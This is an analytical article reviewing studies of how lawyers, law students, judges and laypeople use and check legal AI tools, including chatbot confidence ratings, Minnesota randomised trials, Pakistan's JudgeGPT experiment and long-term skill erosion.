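A hypothetical contracts lawyer in Delhi has practised for twenty years and written hundreds of opinions, so she has the legal knowledge and the skill. She starts asking a chatbot for first answers and has it rate its confidence in each from 1 to 10. To save time, she checks only the answers rated 8 or lower.

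In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three chatbots 60 questions on Indian contract law in early 2026 and requested the same kind of rating. We can work out from their results how the lawyer's method would have performed.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers out of 60 | Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 | Wrong answers she would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
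| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 0 |

She would probably have recognised many of these errors if she had looked. For example, a buyer whose seller breaks the contract must give 30 days' written notice before paying someone else to perform it and suing for the cost. Perplexity's answer contained an invented seven-day period instead. A contracts specialist could spot that, but not if she takes the rating for a measure of accuracy and skips the answer. (The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have pushed the ratings up. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2.)

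Experiments on AI help rarely measure the three kinds of knowledge separately. Most compare people who do a task well with people who do it badly, and the group that benefits has varied between trials.

### The Minnesota trial

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota Law School published a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. They tested their prediction that people who let AI digest the law for them would later struggle to reason about it alone.

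Each student played a law firm associate and did four tasks on one problem about servitudes on personal property (restrictions that bind whoever owns an object). Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, gives the instructions and time limits.

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the rule, from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
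| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Schwarcz says in an American Arbitration Association interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, that the AI group also got advice on how to use the tool. The advice was to upload the sources and ask Gemini for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask about anything unclear. The trial therefore tested AI together with a sensible way of checking it.

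Students with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. In the third task, the students who had used AI earlier wrote better memos than the control group, even though nobody had AI for that task.

Schwarcz attributes the students' later advantage to AI having helped them understand the rule. The advantage disappears when the researchers control for the quality of the first memo, so it does seem to come from that memo. But the students could consult the first memo while they wrote the second, so those with better first memos had better notes, whether or not they understood the law any better. The quiz is a better test of understanding because the students answered it from memory, and the study's abstract, reproduced in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), reports only that AI did not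 reduce comprehension.

Whether a good memo comes from good notes or a good grasp of the law makes little difference to the client. It matters more to someone who has to check AI output, because she will meet errors that her notes don't cover.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources and write a memo. One of the trial's authors replied that the sources came to less than 5,000 words, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group took 69.46 minutes on average. But that average is so close to the limit that many students must have worked almost to the end. The control group might have caught up with a few more hours, though the author made the better point that lawyers often don't have that much time.

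### Strong drafts that got worse

In the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini. Weak drafts often got better, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

This tested checking as much as writing, because the students had to review each change to a text they knew well and reject the bad ones. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired after almost three hours and accepted small wording changes that blurred their meaning. Such changes are hard to notice in one's own text because the writer already knows what she meant. Schwarcz acknowledges that this explanation is speculation.

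Regression to the mean could also explain why strong drafts seem to get worse and weak ones better. Suppose the true quality of the drafts averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and each grade misses the true quality by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Drafts graded 75 then have an average true quality of only 72, because some were graded too generously. If someone graded the same drafts again, unchanged, those first graded 75 would average 72, and those first graded 45 would average 48.

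Schwarcz doesn't mention this possibility in the interview, and the design of the last task can't rule it out. Everyone revised with AI, so there is no comparison group of people who revised by hand, whose strong drafts might also have seemed to decline. The researchers could still get a fair idea of the
 effect by having a second person grade the original drafts, then using the first grade to pick out the strong drafts and the second as the starting point for measuring change.

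Regression is probably weaker here than between two separate memos, because a revision keeps much of the original text and only the luck of the grading changes. Regression also couldn't cancel out a large benefit. In the example, if Gemini had raised every draft by ten points, the strong drafts would still have gained seven. So whichever explanation is right, AI apparently did little for the best writers at this stage.

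### Earlier trials with older models

An earlier trial did include a comparison that guards against regression to the mean. In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*) had 59 Minnesota law students draft a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, after about two hours of training videos. Half used GPT-4 for the first two tasks and half for the last two.

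GPT-4 cut the time by 12% to 32% but had little effect on quality. On a four-point scale, the average grade rose by 0.24 for the contract, 0.17 for the complaint and 0.07 for the handbook, and fell by 0.07 for the memo. Only the gain on the contract was clearly larger than chance would produce.

On the contract and the complaint, the weakest students seemed to gain the most. To test this, Choi and colleagues looked at how well a student's grade on one task predicted her grade on another. Without AI, a student who scored one grade higher than a classmate on another task scored 0.66 of a grade higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, her lead was only 0.16. For the contract, the lead was 0.56 without AI and 0.19 with GPT-4. Regression to the mean lowers both figures in each pair, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

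The comparison is weak in a different way, because the unaided figure for the complaint comes from students whose other unaided task was the contract, while the figure with GPT-4 comes from students whose unaided tasks were the handbook and the memo. Drafting a contract may have more in common with drafting a complaint than writing a handbook does. Choi and colleagues say they assume that every task predicts the others equally well, but their own results cast doubt on this, since the figures for the handbook and the memo without AI were only 0.01 and 0.29. No student did both a drafting task and one of the other two without AI, so we can't tell how much of the levelling came from GPT-4 and how much from the pairing of tasks.

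Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found a similar pattern in law school exams. GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and it helped students at the bottom of the class, while those at the top did worse with it.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two products from 2024 on upper-level law students: Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Both improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. With these better tools, the strong students gained too, Schwarcz says in the interview.

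| Tool and when students used it | Effect on quality | Strong performers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four legal tasks, 2023 | Small and uneven | Little or no gain |
| Vincent AI and o1-preview, tools of 2024 | Better with both | Gained |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, revising a finished memo, 2025 | Weak drafts often better | Sometimes worse |

The first two rows suggest that a mediocre model can't help a good student much, while a better one can. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than o1-preview, so the result in the last row must have another cause. That cause may be the task, since a careful writer who polishes finished work has more to lose than one who starts from a blank page, or it may be regression to the mean.

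These results aren't fully independent, because Schwarcz worked on all the trials and the participants were students, most of them at one selective law school. The trials also graded the finished work rather than counting how many of the AI's mistakes the students caught. A student could hand in a good memo because she corrected a flawed draft or because the draft was already good. The closest evidence on errors is that Vincent AI didn't increase the number of hallucinations in the students' work, but that could be because the tool produced few or because the students removed them.

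Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI than juniors do, because judging other people's work is a large part of their job. That is plausible for research and first drafts, but less obvious for revision, where the students who wrote best on their own benefited least. If fatigue was the reason, a rested senior lawyer should not have the same problem. But if the model tends to replace precise wording with average wording, the lawyers who write most precisely have the most to lose. Nobody has run the experiment with practising lawyers.

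### What tool training changed for judges

Pakistan's trial judges resemble the lawyer in Delhi. The judges in one large experiment had an average of 11.5 years of judicial experience and decided an average of 115 cases a month, but only about a quarter were familiar with large language models. For this experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and varied whether the judges learned how to use it.

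They randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 courts to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The first group is large because the judicial academy wanted as many judges as possible to get the full course. The course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. The judges saw examples of good and bad answers and practised checking them against the sources. JudgeGPT runs on models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. It searches about 129,000 documents, nearly all of them court opinions, and its footnotes link to the passages it retrieved.

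Judges who took the specific course used the tool four times as much as judges who had the same tool but took the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise a text and less often to answer open-ended questions of law.

The shift makes checking easier, because a judge can compare a tidied paragraph with her own version much faster than she can check an answer about the law. The course therefore seems to have reduced the risk partly by steering judges away from outputs that are hard to check. This could work even if they got no better at spotting errors, and the experiment didn't measure whether they did. Using AI to improve a text still carries some risk, as the strong drafts in Minnesota suggest.

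The courts also resolved more cases. The records list results by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more trained judges to districts with fewer. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. That is about as many as one and a third participating judges normally decide in a year.

Deciding more cases is an improvement only if the decisions are still right. Mehmood and colleagues check this using appeals, which fell slightly per 1,000 resolved cases. This is somewhat reassuring, because more losing parties would probably have appealed if the tool had led judges into many glaring mistakes.

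An appeal rate is a poor measure of errors. It misses mistakes that the losing party didn't notice or lacked the money or patience to fight, and it includes appeals that fail. The records also end in 2024, so they may miss later appeals. No one can connect a district's rate to the decisions that judges made with JudgeGPT.

The appeal rate can fall even when the decisions have not changed. Suppose a district resolves 29,200 cases a year and 50 of every 1,000 are appealed, for a total of 1,460 appeals. If JudgeGPT frees up time to resolve 1,848 more cases, all simple ones that nobody appeals, the rate drops to 47 per 1,000, although every other case ended as it would have without JudgeGPT.

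Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges had written before and after the course, and had GPT compare them for clarity, facts, reasoning and overall quality. GPT rated the later opinions slightly better. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged some of the same comparisons agreed with GPT 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). GPT's comparisons are therefore a fair measure of how good an opinion seems to a reader, but an opinion that misreads a precedent can still seem good to a reader who doesn't look it up.

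### When the user can't judge the answer

Schwarcz advises using AI only where one can assess and explain its reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Many people who ask chatbots about the law can't do that.

Law students are a borderline case. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases to a court can lead to contempt proceedings, yet 53% cross-checked AI output only sometimes, so knowing the penalty evidently isn't enough to make people check consistently. Most (71%) had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

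Experience with the tool's failures may work better. Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that students become careful after encountering fake citations, but acknowledge that a single survey can't show which came first. It is at least as likely that careful students find more fake citations, since a student who never looks up a case won't discover that it is fake. The 21% who reported no fake citations may therefore include the people who most need to check. The survey also relied on volunteers to describe their own habits, which they probably overrated.

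People without legal training have even less basis for judging AI advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 288 people in Britain. The researchers had both GPT-4o and British lawyers answer 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In two of the experiments, people who didn't know where the advice came from were more willing to act on GPT-4o's than on the lawyers'. In the third, a separate group could tell the two sources apart more often than chance.

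One of the questions shows why this preference is worrying. A person wrote that their father had got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. GPT-4o accepted the name of the law as given and said that the section prohibits obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket was probably about section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking a traffic order for a particular road, and mentioned a possible fine of up to £1,000. GPT-4o's answer reads more smoothly, but the person asking would need to know the law already to see that it may be about the wrong offence.

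Schneiders and colleagues measured people's stated intentions, but not their actions or the accuracy of the advice. Preferring a chatbot isn't a mistake if its advice is good, and models have improved since GPT-4o. But the participants had no means of judging legal accuracy, so we can't expect them to filter out wrong answers.

If a New York judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, a person without a lawyer must review and certify an AI-assisted filing, just as an attorney must. Williams knows of no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI legal writing. Many of them would have no help without a chatbot, since low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems.

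A litigant without a lawyer can check some of a chatbot's work. She can look up whether a case exists, and she knows what happened to her, so she may notice a false statement of fact that a lawyer would miss. She is much less able to tell whether a real case supports her argument, or whether the chatbot has left out the defence that would win. A polished filing may hide these gaps from her. Williams mentions that some judges find AI has made such filings better organised but not better argued.

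CABINET's designers would give beginners worked examples and not show them the classifier's proposals. A general chatbot gives beginners and experts the same finished document. The model rule doesn't distinguish between them either, though only experts have the skill that careful review requires.

### Does long use erode the skill?

A user who has all three kinds of knowledge today may still lose them. If lawyers learn to recognise a bad argument by writing and rejecting many of their own, they lose that practice when a tool does the writing.

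The evidence that AI erodes skill in legal work is indirect. The Minnesota team based its prediction on research in other fields, which found that people engage less with material when AI processes it for them. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters which concluded that people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better. They also describe a study of management consultants, in which those who did worse with AI tended to adopt its output without questioning it. These findings concern effort while people are using the tool, so they make a lasting loss of skill plausible but don't demonstrate it.

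The Minnesota students, however, showed no loss of comprehension after using AI and did better work once they stopped using it. Schwarcz warns against reading too much into this, and thinks a different design might have produced the decline the team expected. The researchers split the work into small steps and told the students to read the sources themselves. An associate who asks a chatbot for a finished memo skips most of the thinking that those steps left to the students.

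People can also gain skill from using these tools. Students in the GPT-4 trial reported getting better at using it over the four tasks, and the Pakistani judges learned which requests suit a language model. But this is knowledge of the tool, and a lawyer could gain it while slowly losing her command of the law or her ability to draft.

None of the legal experiments lasted long enough to detect that. The Minnesota session took three hours, and the Los Angeles study of default judgments took four. Students in the GPT-4 trial spent just under eight hours on their tasks. The follow-up survey of the Pakistani judges came about three months after their course, but it only recorded their views and didn't test what they could do without JudgeGPT.

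Schwarcz considers long-term loss of skill the biggest risk of legal AI but says there are no data on it. First-year students in Schwarcz's classes are not allowed to use AI at all, because they first have to learn to ask the questions that expose a weak answer. Schwarcz is less worried about senior lawyers, whose habits are already formed. If that is right, the danger won't show up for a while. Today's experts learned largely without generative AI and may go on checking its output well for years, but the lawyers who replace them will have learned with it.

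Law firms have only a weak incentive to look into this, because they get faster work now, while any harm to an associate's skills appears years later, perhaps at another firm. Schwarcz says, admittedly with some cynicism, that many firms don't care how their lawyers develop in the long run.

A proper test would follow new lawyers for several years. Researchers would periodically give them a document with known errors, count how many they found without AI, and compare the results with those of lawyers who rarely use the tools. This would be expensive, and Schwarcz has not yet found the money to pay 100 practising lawyers for a single three-hour session.
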